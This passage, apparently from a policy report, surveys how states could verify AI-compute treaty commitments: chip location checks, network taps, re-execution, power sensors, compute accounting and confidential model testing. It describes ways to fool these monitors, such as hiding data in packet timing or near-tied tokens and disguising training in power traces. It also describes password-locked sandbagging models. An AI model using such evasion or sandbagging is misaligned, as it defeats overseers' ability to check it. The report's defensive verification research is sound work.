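Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that secure location checks were two to four years away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of that study, published in March 2026, still concludes that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. New chips with better protection would take more than a year to make up most of the world's stock. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s early would cost $120 billion. It would be cheaper to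 seal each existing chip in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installers would first need to find the chips, so this would not help with chips that are already hidden.

Some designers would go further and make chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a signed licence. A hidden data centre would then soon become useless even if nobody found it. But whoever issued the licences could also switch off a rival's economy. Baker and colleagues outline a compromise in which a few of the prover's own chips issue the licences, and the verifier watches all communication with those chips but has no veto.

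### American law and China's objections

US law is closer to requiring location checks than any treaty is, though the aim is to stop restricted chips from reaching China. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act for this purpose in May 2025. One of its sponsors, the physicist and congressman Bill Foster, had told Reuters that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. In November 2026, negotiators were considering adding the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

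The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department decide much of how exported chips are checked. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. This could be a location check by signal delay, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would also satisfy the text. Rehman, who claims no legal training, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when a periodic audit is coming can move the evidence first. The Center for AI Safety, which is campaigning for the Act, considers the choice of methods an advantage because audits suit chips that are kept offline.

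Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the story from MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

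Some working versions of chip tracking exist. The Center for AI Safety reports prototypes on H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* repeats a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. These examples make it hard to accept the industry's claim that tracking is infeasible for ordinary commercial use. They are much weaker evidence that tracking would work against an owner with the resources of a state, because Alphabet owns the chips it tracks and has no reason to attack its own system.

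The Chinese government has treated such features as a threat. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The objection has some merit even if the H20 has no backdoor, because a buyer cannot easily confirm that a foreign chip that reports its location does nothing else. Both countries would need to trust a shared verification system, so a tracking feature that one designed to enforce export controls against the other is a poor starting point.

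Even if the Act passes and the technology works, it would cover only part of what a treaty needs. The Act applies to chips that leave the United States, so China would learn nothing from it about the chips in American data centres, and it does not cover chips that Chinese firms design and make at home. The location data would also be too coarse. Tom's Hardware describes a system that identifies the country a chip is in, which is enough to reveal smuggling across a border. But if the illustrative state moved chips from a declared site to a secret one in the next province, the system would still show them in the right country. A verifier could locate chips more precisely by placing servers near each declared site, but it would again need the host's permission.

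### Visiting suspect sites

Confirming that a site holds undeclared chips eventually requires a physical inspection. An image or a tip can direct inspectors to a building, and once inside they can quickly tell whether it contains thousands of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection of data centres as highly feasible and available within a year. MIRI suggests inspectors could begin almost immediately once states agreed to let them in.

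Inspectors can only visit sites that someone already suspects, so the value of a visit depends on how the site was chosen. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections for undeclared clusters, like satellite images, as a supplement to other methods. Inspections can also do serious harm to the host state, because they may expose a weapons laboratory that contains no AI chips.

Inspectors also need to look for hidden clusters inside declared data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies the design of nuclear plants, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure they contain no concealed rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centres. An extra hall is much easier to notice during construction than afterwards.

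A team that suspects an underground site could place sensors nearby to detect vibration from cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this as a way to confirm a suspicion, because the sensors work only at close range and damping can weaken the signal.

### Evidence from people

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might reveal the project to others. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists leave out most of the electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants who would know about a new data centre, even if they did not know its purpose.

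A violation is more likely to be reported when more people are involved. If each of 287 people has a 1% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 94%. For a team of 20 with a 0.1% chance each, it is 2%. The 1% and 0.1% figures are invented, and real colleagues do not decide independently, because they watch one another and a government would choose them for their loyalty.

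A whistleblower programme gives insiders a safe way to report and a reason to do so. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three whistleblowers helped expose the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards to the whistleblowers. But they were reporting a company to their own government. An engineer who reports a secret state project to a foreign inspector may face a treason charge, and a financial reward would not make up for that risk.

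To reduce the danger, Baker and colleagues propose that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier has secured. Each employee would spend the same amount of time there, whether or not they had anything to report. Inside, employees could read the parts of their employer's declaration about their own work and say whether they are true. This matters because many people could recognise a false statement without knowing that a violation had taken place. A technician might know, for example, that a hall listed as empty had been running for months. Asylum could protect those who spoke, and the programme would pay rewards only for allegations that someone else could confirm.

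Interviews can also get information from people who do not intend to reveal anything. Employees who have agreed to lie must keep their stories consistent under questioning, which is difficult in a large group. To protect trade secrets, the parties would agree in advance on which questions are allowed. Better lie detectors would make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

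These methods cost little and need no new hardware, so they could operate from the first day of an agreement. They can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, because extracting a chip's key, altering a register or building a data centre in an unusual place takes accomplices. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which would probably require help from one of the few companies with experience of building them.

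Researchers disagree about how useful human sources are for detecting small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these sites to yield less information because each one employs fewer people. Baker and colleagues argue that a project split among many sites still needs many accomplices overall. Their argument is stronger for detecting that a project exists, since spreading chips over a hundred buildings does not reduce the number of people who install and maintain them. It is weaker for identifying what the project is, because someone who looks after a single room of servers may see nothing unusual.

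### Small teams and automated research

A government determined to hide a forbidden project could restrict knowledge of its purpose to a small vetted group and keep the group's members under surveillance. For this reason, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the methods that rely on people would be. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. The American public learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, but Soviet intelligence had known of the work for years, first through sources in Britain and later through spies at Los Alamos.

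AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers, so a secret project would probably need fewer researchers today than are listed as contributors to GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Baker and colleagues expect some human involvement to continue even if AI replaces the engineers, because people would still give the orders and maintain the data centres. That is plausible, but a verifier that relies on interviews with researchers should then plan to interview more builders and technicians, who often know less about what the chips are doing.

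Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone on the project would have to remove that training, and that person would be another potential witness. Relying on this would be unwise, since one or two trusted people might be enough to remove the training.

### What only a major state can do

An international organisation could carry out several of these checks as well as a government could. It can buy satellite images, collect public records, keep a register and interview staff, if its members give it access, but it cannot easily recruit spies or intercept messages. Baker and colleagues observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. They add that states would take on new risks by authorising an international body to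 spy on them.

Intelligence services are valuable here because they don't need the prover's consent and can gather many kinds of evidence. They can recruit an official who approved a secret site or break into a contractor's computers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider intercepting a data centre's traffic less promising, because the distinctive exchanges between chips during training stay inside the building. Most states can do little of this intelligence work against the United States or China. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller members of an agreement might trust the two powers to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations.

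Relying on national intelligence agencies to find undeclared data centres would leave the smaller members dependent on evidence they cannot examine. An agency may refuse to reveal how it learned of a hidden site because it could lose the source, and other states would then have to decide whether to accept its word against its rival's. States could share intelligence with third parties, but they would choose what to pass on.

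The United States also has better access to trade information than China. The companies that design the most widely used AI chips are American, and the main suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment are in the United States or allied countries. The US government can require many of these firms to hand over sales records. China has no comparable power over the companies that supply American data centres, so under a purely bilateral agreement it would probably start with a less complete count of its rival's chips.

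## Checking what declared data centres compute

Once inspectors know where a state's chips are, they still have to establish what the chips compute. They need to know this to check two of the four claims: that the state reports its work accurately, and that its declared chips do no other work. The evidence can come from the chips, from devices on the network cables, from rerunning a sample of the work, or from sensors that measure the chips' power use.

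### Chips that sign a record of their work

Secure boot is a chip feature that controls which system software can run. When the chip starts, it checks the software's digital signature and loads the software only if an approved party has signed it. The system software governs everything the chip does afterwards, so an approved version could log each job and sign the entry with a private key that the owner cannot read. Baker and colleagues call these signed entries workload certificates. One certificate might confirm that a set of weights came from particular code and data, and another that a particular model wrote a particular answer. If the owner cannot switch secure boot off, the chip might issue a certificate for every job, and the prover could not suppress the incriminating ones.

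To check a certificate, a verifier may need to examine the code and data behind it, which the prover wants to keep secret. Confidential computing is meant to allow this check without revealing them to the verifier. The two sides agree on a checking program and read its code. The prover encrypts its data so that only that program, running on a particular chip, can decrypt it. The chip then runs the program and signs the result, which might be only a pass or a fail. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built such features or announced plans for them.

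This method gives the most direct view of the computation. Devices outside the chip have to infer what it is doing, which leaves room for error and evasion. But the method's evidence comes from the prover's own chip, so the verifier has to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. China would have to trust Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust Huawei. The chip's maker also normally decides which system software to approve, although Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that authority to the verifier.

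Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chipmakers, sometimes on small budgets. Owners cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, so fixing one could mean replacing millions of chips, at the enormous cost estimated earlier. Customers buy AI chips for their speed, so chipmakers also have a commercial reason to put speed ahead of security. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices, which engineers can design purely for security and add to chips already in use.

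### Network taps and commitments

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. A foreign state cannot take that copy away, since it would contain customers' questions and perhaps the model itself, so it keeps only a hash of the data. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. A prover that has handed over a hash is therefore committed to the original file, which it can produce later but cannot replace with another.

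*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap of this kind for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the prover cannot, or if the data do not match its declaration, the verifier has found a discrepancy.

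Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The hashes leave by optical fibre, and a splitter divides the light so that each side receives a copy. The splitter has no processor to subvert. The prover calculates the same hashes itself to confirm that nothing else has left the building. The verifier can check that the prover has not altered the hashes on the way.

A prover might still hide messages in the addressing fields of data packets or in the timing gaps between packets. To prevent this, the device overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Whoever chose the random numbers could also use them to send messages, so both sides contribute. Each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two.

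A tap at the edge of a site records the data that enters and leaves but cannot show what happens inside. A state could still train a forbidden model there, but it could not get the results out unnoticed. Taps between the chips would show much more, because chips training one model constantly exchange data. But Baker and colleagues point out that some of these connections are proprietary or sit in the same package as the chip, so the most revealing taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware. If the traffic is encrypted, the prover also has to share the keys.

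Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips instead of recording them. Inspectors could, for example, let groups of 128 chips communicate freely within the group but limit each group to a low-bandwidth link to the outside. The link could carry text answers but not the data that many groups would need to exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the cabling but no access to code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. The restriction would be less effective against training methods that exchange data less often.

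Nobody has yet tested the design by Cankaya and colleagues in hardware. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times less than a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at such a cable's full speed, so this gap does not look fundamental. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They intend the design to fit existing sites with 100,000 chips or more.

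### Running a sample of the work again

A hash proves that the prover has not changed a record since committing to it, but the record may have been false from the start. The verifier can check this by rerunning some of the work on chips it trusts. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how the verifier would draw random samples from the committed records and rerun the recorded work on machines with no connection to the outside. The fast chips that repeat the work do not need to be especially secure, because small, simple devices compare the results and control what data gets out.

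For training, the method relies on checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save as they go. The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the declared training steps on the declared data, and compares the result with the later one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for customers of commercial AI services. In that protocol, the data must match their hashes exactly, but the recalculated numbers only have to agree within a tolerance.

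The tolerance is necessary because computers round their results. Adding *a* and *b* first and then *c* can give a slightly different total from adding *b* and *c* first and then *a*, and an AI chip changes the order of its sums depending on what else it is processing. A small difference can change which word a model chooses, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same input through the same software produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely word every time.

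Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, who cite that experiment, developed a way to tell rounding from a false claim. A language model gives every possible next token *i* a score, *ℓᵢ*. The software adds a random number, *gᵢ*, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*.

The random numbers come from a starting value, or seed. If the prover has to use an agreed seed, the verifier can reproduce them exactly, and an honest prover's totals will differ from the verifier's only through rounding. The verifier finds the token *v* that it would have chosen and compares it with the token *c* that the prover reported:

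*d* = *zᵥ* − *z꜀*.

When the prover reports the verifier's best token, *d* is zero. Suppose the verifier's two best tokens have totals of 7.31 and 7.30. Rounding could easily reverse their order, so an honest prover might report the second, giving a *d* of 0.01. A reported token with a total of 5.10 would give a *d* of 2.21, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier averages *d* over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on trusted hardware.

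With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish the declared model from a version compressed to four bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The check adds no overhead for the prover. Checking the answers is also typically three to five times faster than producing them, because the verifier already has the complete text and can process all its tokens together.

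The method worked less well when the honest runs came from different types of chip. For one model, accepting results from both Nvidia's A100 and its H200 widened the normal variation so much that a small change in temperature became hard to detect. A verifier could therefore detect changes more reliably by using the same chips as the prover, but it would again face the problem of trusting the chips' maker. Baker and colleagues suggest having the prover convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware as a cross-check. An expert they interviewed said that imitating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real one, so this would be practical only for tiny samples.

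Any tolerance also gives a prover room to smuggle data out. When two tokens are nearly tied, the prover can choose between them to encode a hidden message, such as part of a model's weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) kept this hidden content below 0.5% of what the output could otherwise carry (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). With that limit, at a site sending out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

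A large site sends out far more than that. Cankaya and colleagues applied the same leakage rate, about 0.1 bits per token, to 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and calculated a leak of 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the prover controls every answer, but it shows that re-execution with a tolerance cannot by itself contain a model at a very large site. The remedy is software that always performs its sums in the same order, so that the verifier can demand an exact match. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software for one of its leading models in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

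Methods for checking training are less mature. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might fabricate checkpoints for training it never did and still pass a partial rerun, and the tests that would expose this need more research. Even a perfect rerun would not show what else the same chips did.

### Sensors for undeclared work

Chips contain counters that report their power use and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these counters to recognise training. Accuracy averaged 98.2% across twenty ways of disguising it but fell to 42.6% on the hardest, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). A more basic problem is that the prover's own software reads the counters, so it could replay readings recorded during a permitted job while a forbidden one ran.

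Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a trained model, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They disguised the training in four ways, and the classifier still detected three of them at least 99% of the time. In the fourth, the chip mostly produced decoy answers and only briefly updated a small set of added weights. Detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but adding a rule to detect the dip in power during each update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

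A classifier trained on examples of forbidden work may miss work disguised in a way nobody anticipated. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a monitor only on permitted work and set it to flag anything else. On a single H200 GPU, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

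The weak point is that inspectors have to record permitted work on the prover's chips. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the best-disguised training run. It raised no extra alarms that might have warned an inspector, and it still detected undisguised training. The absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence until inspectors have tested the monitor by planting and disguising training themselves. Kimpson used one very small model, but a company serving hundreds of models would have to record every kind of permitted work.

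Probes on individual chips may also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used such physical signals to recover models' architecture and weights. A prover would probably object less to a slow meter on the building's main supply, which measures only the combined power draw of thousands of chips.

Such a meter could still detect large training runs. The chips in a run typically compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method of tracking this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of observations.

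They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. The strongest version went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. If that held at full scale, the forbidden 90-day run in the illustrative state would need 249,000 to 473,000 chips instead of 129,000, which would be much harder to hide in the accounts. The power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

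### Compute accounting in the illustrative state

Compute accounting combines these checks. Over 90 days, the illustrative state's million chips supply 90 million chip-days, and a forbidden run would take 11.6 million (these figures are invented). The state declares how it used the total, and the verifier works out how much of each declared use it can confirm.

| Declared use | Declared (million chip-days) | Confirmed | Unexplained |
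|---|---|---|---|
| Answering users | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| Training runs below the limit | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Scientific computing | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Idle or under repair | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 90 | 77 | 13 |

For the first three entries, the verifier draws a random sample from the committed records that taps provide, reruns it, measures how long the work takes on well-run chips, and scales up the result. Sensors check the idle entry, which matters because 12 million chip-days would be enough for a forbidden run by themselves. The verifier finds that the answers to users needed only 41 million chip-days, which leaves 9 million unaccounted for. The other gaps bring the unexplained total to 13 million, so the verifier cannot rule out a forbidden run.

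The state replies that it keeps chips loaded with a model overnight in case demand rises. Power records show that the chips spent 7 million of the missing chip-days waiting. That leaves 6 million unexplained, too few for a forbidden run within the 90 days. But the same gap every quarter would be enough for two slower runs in a year, so the verifier has to keep it below about 2.9 million chip-days a quarter.

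How small the gap can get depends partly on the sensors, and a power meter measures the amount of computation surprisingly badly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work a meter could miss. The energy per operation varies with the number format and the data. In their tests on A100 chips, the dearest operations took about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest. A prover can do its declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work:

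hidden operations ≤ [(*r*high − *r*low) × declared operations + spare overhead] ÷ *r*hidden.

Here *r*high and *r*low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could take, and *r*hidden is the least that a hidden one could take. The spare overhead is the uncertainty about the energy a chip uses apart from computing. Once the verifier has confirmed the number format, a declared operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one as little as 0.51. Each declared operation can therefore mask about two hidden ones, as long as the chip has time to run them.

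In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden operations may use a faster number format. Kimpson and colleagues also carried out an attack that hid work equal to 41% of capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. The worst case falls to 34% if the verifier re-executes the declared work to measure its energy and knows the speed of the prover's chip clocks, but no method for finding that speed is ready for use. It falls to 5.9% with two more assumptions, one about the kind of work the prover would hide and the other that the chips are never cold.

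Those percentages refer to peak speed. If the illustrative state's chips run at half their peak, a forbidden run needs about 6.4% of their peak capacity over 90 days. An error of 34% could hide five such runs. An error of 5.9% is slightly too small to hide one run over 90 days, but over a full year it could hide more than three. This comparison is rough because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and do not offer a bound for a whole site, but it shows that a verifier should not rely on total energy alone. Changes in power draw over time and records of network traffic can reveal training that the energy total would miss.

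### How close the technologies are to use

The four technologies demand different kinds of trust and investment.

| Technology | Works with existing chips | Hardware the verifier must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip records | Only if their security proves good enough | The prover's chips, and so their designer and manufacturer | Possibly replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Yes at the edge of a site; the strongest internal taps need redesigned hardware | Its own devices | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration, then one or more devices per site |
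| Re-execution | Yes | The chips in the secure facility | A separate cluster, and storage for the prover's records |
| Power sensors | Yes | Its own sensors | From one meter per building to one probe per chip |

Researchers disagree about how soon states could depend on any of these methods. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort on separate devices would be enough. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they studied still needed years of research. Cankaya and colleagues give a timeline of months, but only for a demonstration.

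Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a state could get round both the features built into chips and the separate devices until research has made substantial progress. They also stress the scale of the work, since precise accounting might need a sensor or tap for every chip, or a million devices in the illustrative state. One per server rack would be far cheaper but less exact.

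Part of the disagreement is about what counts as ready. A small team may build a working tap in months, but a treaty needs one that a hostile intelligence service has tried and failed to defeat. The experiments of 2026 support the cautious view. Detection improved rapidly, but some attacks still worked in several experiments, and in every experiment the researchers chose the attacks themselves. Both current-probe studies used a single H200, hosted by the same company.

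That company, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is also building a pilot on a full rack of H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, so it would test whether committed records and re-execution work together. Amodo has not given detection rates for the pilot. It is separately developing power analysis and a way to wipe a chip's memory.

A second company, Lucid Computing, is running a test bed that addresses the problem of researchers choosing their own attacks. The test bed is inside a government-funded research institute, on a cluster that runs real work, according to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The institute's own team attacks the equipment following a plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the two sides agree on the rules for publication before testing begins. Amodo, which describes the equipment as racks of H100 servers, says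 the published results will include failures. In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid also offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings, though it does not guarantee any AI chips there.

These efforts are small compared with what a treaty would require. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that a workshop in May on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew just over 100 researchers and engineers. A government that wanted these tools within a few years could speed up the work considerably by paying people to attack them now.

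Negotiators can already match verification tools to the promises they want to check. A limit on total training compute requires nearly all of the tools together. A promise to use certain chips only for running models is easier to check, because inspectors can restrict the chips' connections or watch for the regular pattern of activity that training produces, without seeing any code.

| Technology | Commitment it suits | Access it needs | Furthest stage reached |
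|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip records | Rules on the code and data used to train a model | Low in routine use, but the maker may have to disclose the chip's design | Commercial features exist; unproven against a state |
| Network taps at the edge of a site | Keeping a model from leaving a site | Medium: a device on every outside link and a guard on the building | Design and software simulation; rack-scale pilot with taps under construction |
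| Limits on links between groups of chips | Using chips only to run models | Medium: cabling, but no code | Proposal based on existing parts |
| Re-execution of answers | Serving only a model that has passed agreed tests | High: weights and sampled inputs, inside a secure facility | Tested on open models; pilot under construction |
| Re-execution of training | Reporting training runs accurately | High: checkpoints, data and code, inside a secure facility | Protocols exist; defences against fabricated records need research |
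| Power probe on each chip | No training on chips declared for other work | High: equipment beside every chip and supervised recordings of permitted work | Tested on single H200 chips |
| Power meter on a building | No large training run at a site | Low: the main electricity supply | Simulation |
| Compute accounting | A limit on total training compute | Very high: a full register of work, plus sensors and re-execution | Methods tested separately; no full trial |

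## Testing models without exposing them

Compute accounting can show that a state stopped a training run short of 10^27 operations, but not what the resulting model can do. The illustrative state promised to test any model before training it past that limit, so someone has to examine the model itself. The prover will not hand over the weights, and the verifier will keep its test questions secret because a developer who has seen them can train the model to answer them well.

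Ordinary testing exposes either the test questions or the model. An evaluator that sends questions to a company's servers shows the company the questions, and an evaluator that runs the weights on its own machines holds a copy of the model. Leaked questions distort results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and another that found that such leaks inflate scores more in larger models.

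### The test, step by step

Trask and colleagues designed a confidential test for companies and outside evaluators, and Harack and colleagues describe a similar one for states. Both designs bring the two secrets together on a machine that neither side can read. For the illustrative state, the test could run as follows:

1. The state pauses training and commits to the model by giving the verifier a hash of its weights.
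2. The verifier writes its tests in private and commits to them in the same way. To make sure its code will work, it practises on a mock model that takes the same kinds of input but contains nothing secret.
3. Both sides read the program that will load the model, ask the questions and score the answers. Either side can refuse to approve it.
4. The machine starts and signs a hash of all the software it is running. Each side compares this with what it approved, and only then sends its encrypted model or tests.
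5. The machine runs the tests, with no connection through which either side could take data out.
6. The program releases the agreed result, perhaps only a pass or a fail, and the machine erases everything else.

The third step is difficult because the code that runs a model may contain trade secrets and the scoring code may reveal the tests. Trask and colleagues address this by breaking programs down into elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which are public and reveal nothing. The owner blacks out the sensitive passages, and a checking tool confirms that they use only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the machine. The verifier still doesn't know how the model works, but it knows that the hidden code cannot leak its questions.

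A zero-knowledge proof would be more elegant, because it uses cryptography alone to establish a fact about secret data. But in 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that such proofs needed far too much computation to use at scale and might not be able to settle every question that comes up under a treaty.

### How each side could cheat

The hash does not stop a prover from submitting the wrong model, because the prover could have committed to a weak one from the start. The verifier therefore has to tie the tested file to the training record. If network taps recorded hashes of the checkpoints during training, the tested weights should match the latest one. After release, rerunning a sample of answers can show whether users are getting the model that passed. Finding a better model trained elsewhere requires compute accounting and a search for hidden sites.

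A verifier could bring a test that collects secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, which might show a rival how to hide its tanks. Restricting the length of the result does not prevent this, because the result needs only one bit. It does stop anyone from stealing the model itself through a series of passes and fails, since a model with 2 trillion weights occupies about 16 trillion bits at one byte per weight.

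The prover can't rule out such a test by reading the questions, because the test would no longer be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Assessors from neutral countries could read the questions instead. Software could randomly replace parts of the test with open-source equivalents, and a sharp change in the test's behaviour would suggest that the verifier had lied about the test's purpose. The verifier would have to commit to its test before learning which checks the test would face. The prover could still refuse the test, but refusing an evidently harmless one would look like an admission of guilt. Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem, because each checking tool needs someone to check it.

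Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability, is the hardest of these tricks to catch. A developer can train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10^21 possible values, so testers will not guess it. Testers often try to bring out hidden skills with a little extra training, but Harack and colleagues warn that a well-locked model may show no trace of the skill for that training to strengthen.

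The remaining defence is to examine how the developer made the model. Inspectors could search the training code and data for signs of a password. They could also use the developer's secret method to train small models on public data, and estimate from these how capable a large one should be. A tested model that fell well short of the estimate would be suspect. Harack and colleagues doubt that even skilled people with full access could catch a locked model without the time and equipment for such experiments. As a fallback, they suggest capping models below the smallest size that could pose a serious threat. The illustrative state would then have to give up much more, because a ban on larger models would replace its duty to test them.

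### A data centre that neither side owns

Harack and colleagues advise negotiators to assume that a capable state with unrestricted physical access can defeat protections built into hardware. The verifier would therefore worry about exposing its test questions in the prover's territory, and the prover about exposing its model in the verifier's. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides help to build and guard, run by a third country or an international institution.

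Engineers from both sides would inspect the building and the equipment before the centre opened. Afterwards, sensors and guards would monitor the entrances and the machines, and nothing would go in or out without both sides' consent. The centre could also encrypt every outgoing file twice, with one key from each side, so that neither side could read a stolen copy alone.

A centre used only for testing could be small. At one byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights fits in the memory of 25 H100 chips, although a realistic test would need more. Baker and colleagues note that engineers still have to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

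Each side might also reserve the right to erase or destroy all the centre's memory unilaterally, in case the other tried to seize it. This would protect secrets, but it would also let a state that expected to fail stop the test. The agreement would have to treat an interrupted test as not taken, so the state would still be barred from resuming training.

Harack and colleagues think a country aligned with neither side would be one of the best places for the centre. The host could take the building by force, as it could an embassy, but would otherwise gain little power from it. Spreading several centres across different countries would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening closure. But a neutral location means the prover has to send its most valuable file abroad, which a government may be unwilling to do for a military model even if it accepts this for a commercial one.

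Harack and colleagues say that construction could start at once, but that nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a facility against the most capable states. Disconnecting it completely from outside networks would help, but would also make it harder to monitor remotely, because the monitoring equipment could not send data out either.

### What the trials have shown

Companies and government institutes have tried the confidential test on ordinary cloud computers, without a neutral building. In 2024, staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the developer Anthropic ran a pilot with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2 (a public model from 2019) and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. With everyone on one call, the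 process took 28 minutes. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest setting up and approving the computation.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint test and run it inside a protected chip. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the pilot had not shown that either organisation would trust the method with anything valuable. The outside researcher could also see the model's full design.

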